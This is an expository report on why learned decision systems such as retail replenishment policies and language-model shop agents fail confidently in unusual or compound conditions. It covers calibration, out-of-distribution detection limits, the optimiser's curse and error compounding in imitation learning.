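# Why Learned Decision Systems Fail Confidently in Unusual Operating Conditions

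## What the problem is and the terms needed to follow it

A replenishment system is software that decides how much of each product a shop or warehouse orders, and when. Many of these systems are trained on records of past sales and deliveries, and they work well in ordinary weeks. Suppose a main supplier stops shipping in the same week that customers start buying far more than usual. Stock is falling and sales are strong, so the system orders more. Nothing arrives and stock keeps falling, so it orders more again, now from a more expensive supplier as well. The system raises no alarm at any point, and a buyer who looked at any one of these orders would probably approve it. Then the first supplier resumes shipping, and the goods all arrive after the rush has ended, leaving the firm with a warehouse full of products it cannot sell.

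A learned decision system is a program that chooses actions by a method it acquired from data, whereas older programs follow rules written by a person. Learned systems set prices, route vehicles and help run power grids. The question is why they can work for years and then fail expensively when conditions turn unusual, with no sign of trouble in their output.

### Three ways to build one

Every such system contains a policy, which is a rule, learned or written by hand, that turns what the system observes into its next action. "When fewer than ten boxes are left, order thirty" is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes in a product's sales history and outputs an order quantity. Engineers produce learned policies in three main ways.

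One approach is to forecast first, then have a separate optimiser or ordering rule make the decision from the forecast. *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written partly at the Chinese retailer JD.com, describes this as common practice in industry. The competition entry described in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) works this way. Each week a model forecasts every item's sales for the next three weeks. A short formula then projects the stock to the week of delivery and orders enough to reach a target, which weighs the cost of a shortage against the cost of leftover goods. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Büyüktahtakın, 2026) makes the general point that a good forecast can still lead to a bad decision. *ORPR* cites studies in which the optimising step amplified small forecasting errors into significant errors in the decision.

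Reinforcement learning can go straight from observation to action. A program tries actions, often in a simulator, receives a score for what follows, and shifts its policy toward actions that scored well. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that restocks Tmall, Alibaba's online mall. For each product, a neural network takes in the category, the supplier, the delivery time, coming promotions, the season and the stock already held or due. It sets a target level of stock, and the system orders enough to reach it. The network learned by replaying past demand through a simplified warehouse where every order arrives after a fixed number of days. By October 2025 the system covered all of Tmall's products, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Xie and colleagues concede that a policy trained with fixed delivery times may hold too little stock if real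 ones vary a lot. They reply, fairly, that the simple model has worked in practice, but that record covers only the delivery times that have occurred.

The newest kind of learned decision system is the language-model agent, a large language model that takes a sequence of actions through software tools. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's office for about a month. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that trial, has since opened a store in San Francisco. An agent named Luna picks the store's products and sets its prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Andon's shops and cafés each have a lead agent, with sub-agents for procurement, logistics and customer messages. A language model learns mostly from text, not from the shop's own records, so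 it is much harder to list the situations its training covered.

### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

That list of situations, together with how often each occurs, is the training distribution. We can describe it for a policy like Tmall's. In one offline comparison, Alibaba trained on 55,000 product histories, each 90 days long. If the histories all cover the same three months, a port closure in the fourth month appears in none of them. The closure is then out of distribution, meaning that the training distribution contains it rarely or never.

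A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that standard theory rules out such shifts by assuming that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and that perfect behaviour on the training range need not constrain behaviour outside it. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) considers a traffic signal controller whose neural network takes in the number of vehicles in each lane. If traffic volumes change, the counts drift away from those in training. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. A shift is harder to detect when that relation changes and the inputs do not. For example, if a road downstream has closed, a familiar count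 of cars may lead to very different traffic over the next few minutes. A check for strange inputs then finds nothing, because every input looks normal.

By some measures, business data can change completely after a model is trained. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared supply-chain transactions used for training with later ones from the pandemic, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Six of seven item-level features scored 1. All six are identifiers for products, customers or lines in a document, so new customers with new codes could produce that score even if trade went on much as before. The scores show that a model can receive inputs unlike any in its training data, but they are a poor measure of how much trading conditions changed.

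A compound event is two or more unusual conditions at the same time, each of which may be familiar alone. The term comes from climate research. *The growth in compound weather and climate event research* (Brett, White and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2012 definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that includes events "that are not themselves extremes" but produce an extreme in combination. Such combinations are rare in any record. If a supplier failure and a demand spike each occur in one week out of 50, independently, they coincide in one week out of 2,500, or about once in 48 years. Real conditions are often linked (a storm can close a port and send people out to stock up), which makes the combination more common than that, though perhaps still not common enough to learn from.

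Two disruptions together can also require a different response than either does alone. Cho, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations*, simulated a used-car business with one policy for restocking and another for prices. After a shock to demand alone or to supply alone, adjusting prices provided most of the benefit. When both shocks occurred together, adjusting prices was not enough, and a system that adapted both policies earned 9.2% more on average than the best one that adapted a single policy. A test programme can easily miss this if it tests disruptions only one at a time. *The Collaboration Paradox* (2025), for example, simulated a slow supplier, late transport, a surge in demand and a sudden loss of stock as four separate scenarios.

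### What confidence means, and how to check it

Confidence is the degree of certainty that a system states or implies by acting, and it can take three forms. First, a system may state a probability, such as 0.9 that a delivery will come on time. Second, it may give a forecast range. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) explains that the Korean and Japanese weather agencies draw a circle that a typhoon's centre should enter with a probability of 70%. A smaller circle at the same probability is a more confident forecast. Third, the system may act without asking anyone. Tmall's network produces an order with no probability attached, and Xie and colleagues note that if shipments ran late without warning, "the policy would proceed all the same".

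A system departs from its normal policy only if its designers have given it a fallback, which is an action for situations it classifies as unsuitable for that policy. The fallback can be a simple rule, a safe stop or a request to a person. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnosis network that should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. This works only if the network's confidence falls when its diagnosis is likely to be wrong.

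Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the system is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should turn out correct. The usual summary of how far a system departs from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

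ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a system predicts whether each of 100 deliveries will be on time. For 60 of them, its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 48 right, so its accuracy is 0.8 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. For the other 40, its confidence is 0.7 and it gets 28 right, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the predictions, which is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

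The weighting can keep the ECE low even when a system performs badly in rare events. Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions, all with a confidence of 0.9. It makes 980 of them in ordinary weeks and gets 882 right, which matches its 90% confidence. It makes the other 20 in a week of disruption and gets 4 right. Overall accuracy is 88.6%, so the ECE is only 0.014, although the system was wrong four times out of five during the disruption. Guo and colleagues' methods for correcting calibration also assume that the data used for the correction and the data the system encounters in use come from the same distribution.

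### Ordering when goods take time to arrive

Lead time is the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods. The supply line is the quantity that a firm has ordered but not yet received. An order-up-to rule, or base-stock rule, is a fixed rule under which a firm orders enough to bring its stock on hand plus the supply line, minus unfilled orders, up to a set target. In the supply chain that Joo and colleagues simulate, customers buy four units a day on average and a shop's order takes four days to arrive. The shop therefore needs 16 units to cover the wait, and a safety stock of 4 brings the target to 20. With 7 units on the shelf, 9 on the way and no unfilled orders, the shop orders 4. If it ignored the 9 on the way, it would order 13 and probably repeat the mistake the next day.

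An order-up-to rule uses the forecast to set a target stock level. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) compares forecasting methods under one common rule of this kind, in which the target covers demand over the lead time and the interval until the next review, plus a safety margin. In the standard formula, that margin grows with the uncertainty of the forecast, so a forecast range that is too narrow leads to too little safety stock.

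### The Beer Game and the people who play it

People handle delayed deliveries badly, and the classic evidence comes from the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills the orders that arrive from the level below and places an order with the level above. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players may not talk to one another. Each case of beer in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each unfilled order costs $1.00. Customers ask for four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, and nothing else changes.

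*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper published as a journal article in 1989, analysed 11 games with 44 players. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, against customer demand of eight, and varied far more than retailers' orders, with 5.5 times the variance. This growth in order swings from retailer to factory is called the bullwhip effect. The teams' costs were about ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and the same information.

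To find out why, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line), and never less than zero

Here α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player counts. The cheapest settings have both equal to 1, which makes the rule very similar to order-up-to. Players' average β was 0.34. Sterman compares a β of zero to a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first has not come yet. One factory player did almost the same thing, reordering about two-thirds of the same shortfall three weeks in a row. Orders reached 50 cases a week, and the stock later rose to 69 cases while the distributor was ordering about five. Afterwards, most players blamed the customers and sketched a wave of demand that had never happened.

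Batch ordering, rationing by suppliers, price swings and the way firms forecast demand, among other causes, also produce the bullwhip effect. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed these operational causes and told every player the distribution of demand, and the effect persisted. It does not seem to be limited to students. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, cite earlier experiments in which students and supply-chain managers got comparable results. Sterman was cautious about generalizing his result. He did not find it credible that real managers forget their own orders, and suspected that the problem lies in markets where no firm can see what its competitors have on order. Still, people do poorly at this task, and a learned system that overorders in a crisis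 may be doing no worse than the people it replaced.

### What counts as the failure

Not every expensive mistake by a learned system is the one at issue. Four conditions have to hold:

1. The system had good results in familiar conditions.
2. It gave no warning: no low probability, no widened range, no request for help.
3. A competent reviewer, looking at each decision alone with the information available at the time, would have passed it.
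4. The decisions together caused a large loss.

The third condition is the hardest to establish. An order for far too many candles fails it if any shopkeeper would have rejected the order on sight. The factory player who overorders is a borderline case, since a reviewer who saw only the backlog would approve each order, but one who also saw the supply line would not. The fourth condition requires comparing the loss with what an order-up-to rule or a human buyer would have lost in the same month, because a bad month costs everyone money. It also concerns tail cost, which is the cost of the worst runs rather than the average run. Passable decisions can lead to such a loss through compounding error, in which each mistake leads to situations where further mistakes are more likely.

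There are five kinds of evidence about these failures. A mathematical argument can prove that confident failure follows from certain assumptions, but it cannot show how often those assumptions hold in a real warehouse. A simulation can isolate a cause by running the same month with and without the supplier failure, although the simulator's author chose the disruptions. Measurements of stated confidence show whether a system's probabilities are reliable, usually on tasks with a checkable answer, which a stocking decision often lacks. Records from deployed systems, such as those from a blackout in San Francisco, document real losses. However, they have no control run and firms have reasons to keep them private, so they are a weak guide to how often failures happen. Trials of remedies can test an explanation, since a fix aimed at the true cause should work better than one aimed elsewhere, but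 only for the disruptions the experimenters included.

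## Theory: why a learned model stays confident where it has no data

A neural network computes its confidence from the same numbers as its prediction. Standard training adds no separate measure of how familiar an input is, so the network's confidence on an unfamiliar input is a by-product of what it learned from familiar ones. That confidence can be too high for several reasons.

### Scores that grow with distance

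*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common type of classifier, the ReLU network, gives one answer a probability close to 1 as an input moves away from the data. A ReLU network is built from units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. As long as the same units are active, meaning that they receive positive numbers, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The patterns of active and inactive units divide the possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the output changes at a constant rate along any straight line.

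Multiplying all of an input's values by a growing factor moves it outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually reaches one that it never leaves. From there on, the score of each class changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class's score eventually exceeds all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to distance.

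The last step is the softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With two classes, the confidence in the leading one depends only on the gap between the scores:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

Suppose the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. At distance 1 the gap is 0.5 and the confidence is 62%. At distance 10 the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%. At distance 20 the confidence is 99.995%, although the network has no examples near there. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant. If the constant is 2, the confidence still reaches 99.3%, but at distance 20 instead of distance 10.

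Hein and colleagues also tested the result by giving trained networks images of random noise and scaling up the pixel values until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The effect was milder in a less artificial test. The animals-and-vehicles network's average confidence fell from 95% on its own test images to 80% on photographs of house numbers, which is still far too high because house numbers belong to none of its ten classes.

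A related result covers the many decision systems that output a quantity rather than a class. According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), the predictions of simple ReLU networks approach a straight line in any direction from the origin. If a network forecasts sales from the size of a discount, its forecasts would therefore continue along a straight line beyond the deepest discount in its data, even though customers can use only a limited amount of the product.

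Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size, keeps the scores from growing without end (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*). Most large language models use it or something similar, so the theorem does not carry over to language-model agents, though a score can stay within limits and still mean 99% confidence. Rashid and colleagues also proved that designers can prevent the effect in ReLU networks by adding a "none of these" class whose score depends on the squares of the network's internal values. Far from the data, that score outgrows all the others.

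For operations, the bigger limit of a theorem about distant inputs is that a compound event may not be distant, in which case the theorem does not explain a failure on it. Suppose a firm measures every variable in standard deviations from normal. A day with demand up by 2 and delivery times up by 2 is √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 from normal. A day with demand up by 3 and everything else normal is farther away, and the training data may well include several such days.

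### When the output drifts to an average

Other experiments found nearly the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on data increasingly unlike the training set. The predictions moved toward one constant answer, the best single answer that could be given without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the overall frequency of each class, so confidence falls as inputs become less like the training data.

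Kang and colleagues traced this drift toward the average answer to how signals pass through a network. An unfamiliar input produces internal patterns that match the learned weights poorly, and the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants in each layer, which together come close to the average answer. This does not contradict the ReLU theorem, because Hein and colleagues let the inputs grow without limit, whereas the mathematical analysis by Kang and colleagues caps their size. An unprecedented mix of ordinary-sized values seems closer to the capped case. The drift has exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network, and nobody can yet predict when it will occur.

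A forecast that falls back on the average is risky in a crisis because the average comes mostly from ordinary days. Suppose a shop sold 100 units a day on 98% of the days in its records and 600 on the other 2%. The average is 110. If a new kind of crisis pushes demand to 600 and the forecast drifts to 110, the shop ends up 490 units short. The order also looks normal, so a reviewer has no reason to stop it. A forecast with a range might do better, since the networks that Kang and colleagues trained to predict a range gave wider ones as the data became stranger, a signal that is missing when a network outputs only a quantity.

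Whether the average prediction leads to a cautious decision depends on what the network learned to predict. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. One network learned to predict the reward of each option. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one of them is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the network declined more often as its predictions drifted toward the average. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because "decline" is never the correct label in its training data. The two networks earned similar rewards on familiar images.

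A stock system may well resemble the ordinary classifier. If it learned to copy buyers' orders, it will drift towards an average order. Even a system that predicts the profit from each action, including "ask a buyer", could drift towards a routine order instead of asking, because on most recorded days a routine order made money and asking only took time. Kang and colleagues tested single decisions and left sequences of decisions as an open question.

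### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe another problem, which lies in how developers choose a model. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The developer can't use these scores to choose between the models, so small chance differences in training determine which one the developer gets.

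The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.1 when β = 0.3 and D = 5, and also when β = 0.15 and D = 20. Both pairs of values fit the early weeks, but infections peak at about 6% of the population with the first pair and about 30% with the second. The paper shows two fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

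The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used for training. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on these images. The reliability of a network's confidence can vary in the same way. Two networks for detecting eye disease had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera in their training data, but clearly different calibration on images from a fifth.

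Models that fit the same data equally well can still disagree about compound events. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units a day, and either a promotion or a heatwave raises that to 200. One model has learned to add the two effects and another to multiply them. If no promotion has ever fallen in a heatwave, both models fit the records perfectly. When one does, the first model predicts 300 units and the second 400, and the records provide no basis for choosing between them. Disagreement between models can serve as a warning, and D'Amour and colleagues note that averaging many separately trained models helps to detect unfamiliar inputs. However, the models' disagreement gives no warning when they all make the same mistake.

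### Why the records lack most combinations

To estimate how often a firm will meet a combination of conditions that its records lack, suppose it tracks 12 conditions, such as a late supplier, a closed port or a promotion. Each is present on 2% of days, independently of the others. Three years of logs cover 1,095 days, so each condition appears on about 22 of them, which is enough to learn something about it.

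A given pair should appear on 1,095 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.44 days. The chance that it never appears is (1 − 0.0004)^1,095, or about 65%. There are 66 possible pairs, so about 43 are missing from the logs. About 218 of the 220 possible combinations of three are also missing.

Yet compound events as a group are fairly common. Two or more conditions are present on 2.3% of days, or about 25 days in three years, which is one every six weeks. In the fourth year, the firm should expect about five days with a pair of conditions that its logs do not contain. An ordinary test would barely show the problem, because a model that failed on every compound day and no others would still score 97.7%.

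The calculation assumes that the conditions are independent, but real conditions often share a cause. Suppose port closures and demand surges each occur on 2% of days, as before, but are much more likely during storms. On storm days, which make up 1% of days, each has an 80% chance of occurring, and on all other days each has a 1.2% chance. The two then coincide on 0.65% of days, about 16 times as often as if they were independent. Over three years, that is about seven days instead of 0.44.

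A three-year log may not contain even seven examples, because storm days come together. If the 1% consists of one 11-day storm every three years on average, about 37% of three-year logs contain no storm at all. In a log without a storm, closures and surges each appear about 13 times, usually on different days. An analyst who multiplied their frequencies would expect them to coincide on 0.015% of days, but the true long-run figure is more than 40 times higher.

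These are counts of gaps in the data, and a model will not necessarily fail at every gap. For example, if the effects of two conditions add together, a model that has learned each one separately may also handle the combination.

### Experiments with several shifts at once

Researchers have tested, mostly with images, whether networks can combine what they learned separately. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six alterations, such as blur, noise or a rotation. They then tested the networks on 160 combinations of two to six alterations. Training a network to represent an image the same way under each individual alteration, a popular method for improving robustness, helped only slightly with the combinations. A modular network, with a separate part to undo each alteration,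 consistently did better.

This suggests that performance on single disturbances is a poor guide to performance on several at once. Mason and colleagues measured how similarly the networks represented the single alterations, and the measure did not correlate with accuracy on the combinations. However, some of the difficulty has nothing to do with learning, because an image with six alterations has lost a lot of information. The researchers also told the modular network which alterations were present, whereas an operations team in a crisis often does not know everything that has gone wrong.

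*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, with more than 100,000 models and 26 methods. It combined three kinds of shift. In the first, two features that are linked in training, such as colour and shape, are no longer linked in the test. In the second, some values are rare in training but common in the test. In the third, some values in the test are entirely new. Simultaneous shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones made little further difference. Methods that helped with one kind of shift also tended to help with the others. These results count against the idea that every extra disturbance multiplies the harm.

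It is unclear how far results from altered images apply to operations. A picture of a cat should still be labelled a cat however much blur and noise are combined. In a supply chain, however, a second disruption can change the correct action, as it did in the used-car simulation by Cho and colleagues. The model then has to find a response that its training never required, which is harder than recognising a familiar object through more distortion.

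### What no detector can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar situations in every case. This limits how far a system can rely on a detector to trigger a fallback. The detector has to learn from familiar examples only and then separate them from unfamiliar ones of an unknown kind. If familiar and unfamiliar situations overlap, the same input could come from either. The task can be impossible even without overlap.

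*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the result for cases where familiar and unfamiliar situations do not overlap. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between the two. Depending on how strict it is, a detector may reject ordinary situations that are new to it or accept strange ones close to its examples. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in every case. When α is 2%, this limit is 1.96%, barely better than the 2% error rate of a detector that never raises an alarm.

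If unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from familiar ones, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works, given enough examples, and suggest that detectors do reasonably well on standard tests because the test data have some similar structure that makes detection easier. But no such gap separates a double disruption with two moderate readings from familiar inputs.

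Many detectors reduce each input to a single score, which discards more information. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2025 paper on image detectors, proves that different distributions can produce the same scores, and that a test based only on the score then cannot tell them apart. The two late, busy days in the example illustrate this.

A day when demand and delivery times are each up by 2 standard deviations scores 2.83 for its distance from normal, the same as a day when only demand is up, by 2.83 standard deviations. A detector that uses only this score must pass both or flag both, even if only the second kind is common in the logs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that this extends to whole distributions of inputs, for which such a detector flags unfamiliar cases at no higher a rate than familiar ones.

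One common type of detector checks whether the network is unsure which label to choose, and another checks whether the network's internal values are far from those in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither check establishes whether the input is unfamiliar. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network had not learned the features that separate cats from dogs, because it did not need them to tell cats from trucks. A stock system has the advantage that its inputs have names, so a firm can check its records to see whether a pair of conditions has occurred together before, provided that someone recorded both.

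A detector could also adjust itself as conditions change, but *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) proves that this has a limit too. Suppose a detector may raise false alarms on at most 10% of normal inputs, and 5% of all inputs are abnormal but look just like the oddest 10% of normal ones. The odd-looking group then makes up 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 14.5% of all inputs. Without labels, the detector cannot distinguish this case from a harmless drift in which the whole group is normal. To stay within its false-alarm limit under such a drift, it can flag only 10 of every 14.5 inputs in the group, so it catches at most 69% of the abnormal inputs. With a 1% limit on false alarms and 2% abnormal inputs, it catches at most 34%. Firms get the missing labels when they learn whether a delivery arrived, but often only after the next few orders have gone out.

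### Choosing the action that looks best

A system can be overconfident about its chosen action even if its estimates are right on average. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Suppose ten order plans are equally good, and a model estimates the value of each with a random error that has a standard deviation of one unit. If the system picks the plan with the highest estimate, that plan will look 1.54 units better than it is, on average. With 100 plans, the figure is 2.5. The effect is weaker when one plan is much better than the rest, because the errors then have less influence on the choice.

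More data also shrinks the overestimate, so it is largest in the situations that the logs cover least. If the logs contain 22 trials of each of the ten plans under some condition, the error in each estimate shrinks by a factor of √22 and the winner looks only 0.33 units too good. If each plan has been tried only once under a pair of conditions, the winner looks 1.54 units too good.

The problem is worse when a system has more data about some plans than others. Suppose the ten plans are still equally good, but nine are familiar, with an error of 0.2 units, and one is unfamiliar, with an error of 2. The unfamiliar plan gets the highest estimate about 44% of the time, compared with 10% if the system chose at random, and when it does, it looks about 1.8 units better than it is. Choosing the highest estimate therefore pulls a system towards the actions it has the least evidence about.

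This is a central difficulty in offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from past records without trying any actions itself. A common method estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards:

value = reward + γ × (highest estimated value at the next step)

Here γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Taking the highest estimate introduces the curse, and the formula then passes the error back to earlier steps. If every step adds an overestimate of 1.54 and γ is 0.9, the total approaches 1.54 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 15.4 units. A program that could try the overrated action would soon get a lower reward than it estimated and correct the estimate, but one that learns only from records can't do this because no buyer ever took the action.

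Designers can lower the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records, or keep the policy close to what buyers did. Both methods reduce the overestimate, but they also steer the system away from new actions. The best response to a double disruption may be one that no buyer has tried.

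## Theory: how reasonable single decisions add up to a large loss

A stock or routing system makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. Reasonable single decisions can add up to a large loss in three ways. A small error can move the system into situations its training never covered, where further errors are more likely. A delay can hide the effects of earlier decisions, so the system repeats them. Many copies of one policy can also act at the same moment, so that a choice that is harmless for one copy becomes harmful for all. These mechanisms can occur together, but they have different causes, and fixing one does not fix the others.

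### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the total loss from small copying errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. To see why, suppose a policy copies an experienced buyer but picks a different action in a share e of steps, measured in the situations that the buyer's decisions lead to. The policy then runs alone for T steps, and each step can add at most 1 more to the loss than the buyer's would.

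Until its first mistake, the policy faces exactly the situations the buyer would have faced, so the error rate e applies. The chance of a mistake somewhere along the way is therefore at most e × T. After the mistake, the policy may be in situations that the buyer never got into, and e gives no information about how it will act there. In the worst case every remaining step goes wrong, at a cost of at most T:

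extra cost ≤ (e × T) × T = e × T²

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected extra cost is 0.1 if each mistake spoils only its own step. If a mistake also spoils every later step, the expected extra cost can reach 10. This happens when all the risk falls on the first step, so that 10% of runs go wrong immediately and have an extra cost of 100 each, while the other 90% have none. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected extra cost is about 4.9. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this second case, in which the learner makes a first error at some step and is "completely lost thereafter".

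The averages hide how unevenly the loss is spread across runs. A firm could watch nine runs out of ten and see perfect performance, because the loss occurs in the remaining one. Since a network can stay confident in unfamiliar situations, the system may give no sign that it has left the buyer's path.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show when the total no longer grows with the square of T. If an expert who took over after a mistake could always recover with an extra loss of no more than u, the total is at most u × T × e. With u = 3, that is 0.3 instead of 10. However, e must now be the error rate in the situations the learned policy itself reaches, which the expert's records do not measure. The paper's training method, DAgger, collects data from those situations by letting the learned policy act,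 asking the expert what to do in each one, and retraining on the answers.

A replenishment system runs indefinitely, so analysts give later costs less weight through a discount factor γ and replace T with an effective horizon of 1 ÷ (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, the loss unavoidably grows with the square of this horizon.

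### Does the penalty for long runs have to exist?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the dependence on the square of T came from how researchers measured error in training. For over a decade, it had looked like a basic property of copying an expert. They studied the log loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. This is also the standard loss for training language models.

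Their proof is about whole runs. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learned policy and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same in the expert's runs as in the learner's. The older analysis guaranteed a small error rate per step and multiplied it by T. Foster and colleagues proved that, with the log loss, the same number of recorded runs can guarantee an equally small chance of a disagreement anywhere in a run.

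Suppose the records are good enough to guarantee a rate of 0.001. Leaving constant factors aside, the older argument bounds the loss at 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200 steps. The newer one bounds it at 0.1 and 0.2. If the maximum loss per run is fixed, as when a single contract is at stake, this bound does not grow with the length of the run. Foster and colleagues also trained policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game and found that performance stayed level or improved slightly as runs got longer.

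The result requires that the model can represent the expert's policy and that the same network is used at every step. The quadratic lower bound in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* still holds because it allows a separate policy for each step, so data from one step doesn't help the model learn what to do at the next. If the expert acts partly at random and every step can add to the loss, the number of recorded runs needed again grows with the square of the run's length.

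The condition about what the model can represent is the least likely to hold in business use. For example, if a buyer cuts orders after a worried phone call from a supplier, a model that sees only stock and sales cannot represent the reason for the cut. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that without this condition, error can again grow with the number of steps. Even if some available model is close to the expert, training with the log loss can pick one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to that number.

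*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this happening with unlimited data. A model has one adjustable number that must serve both a common situation and a rare one, which occurs in one run out of H, where H is the number of steps. Setting the number to zero fits the common situation perfectly and gets only the rare one wrong. But the log loss adds up a large penalty over all H steps of the rare run, which pulls the number to a value that fits the common situation badly. In the same way, a few crisis weeks in the records could make a small model behave badly in ordinary weeks. For a simple class of models, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient training method that limits the factor to about the square root of H, roughly 10 instead of 100 for a run of 100 steps. They also proved, under a standard assumption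 in computer science, that no efficient method that returns a model from the same class can do better in general. This growth does not depend on the policy drifting into strange situations, so it adds to the problem that Ross and Bagnell described.

### When the action is a quantity

The original bound and the log-loss result both count any difference from the expert's action as a mistake, even an order for 103 boxes instead of 104. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a policy can come very close to the expert's quantities everywhere and still never match one exactly. Its error rate by this measure is then 100%, so the bounds give no useful guarantee.

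They also proved that the error can grow much faster than quadratically. In some systems, even though disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable, any similarly smooth learned policy can suffer an error that grows by at least 5% a step until it reaches a ceiling. At 5% a step, an error that stays below the ceiling grows about 131-fold in 100 steps. If disturbances do not die out by themselves, the error can double at every step whatever the training method, growing 1,024-fold in ten steps.

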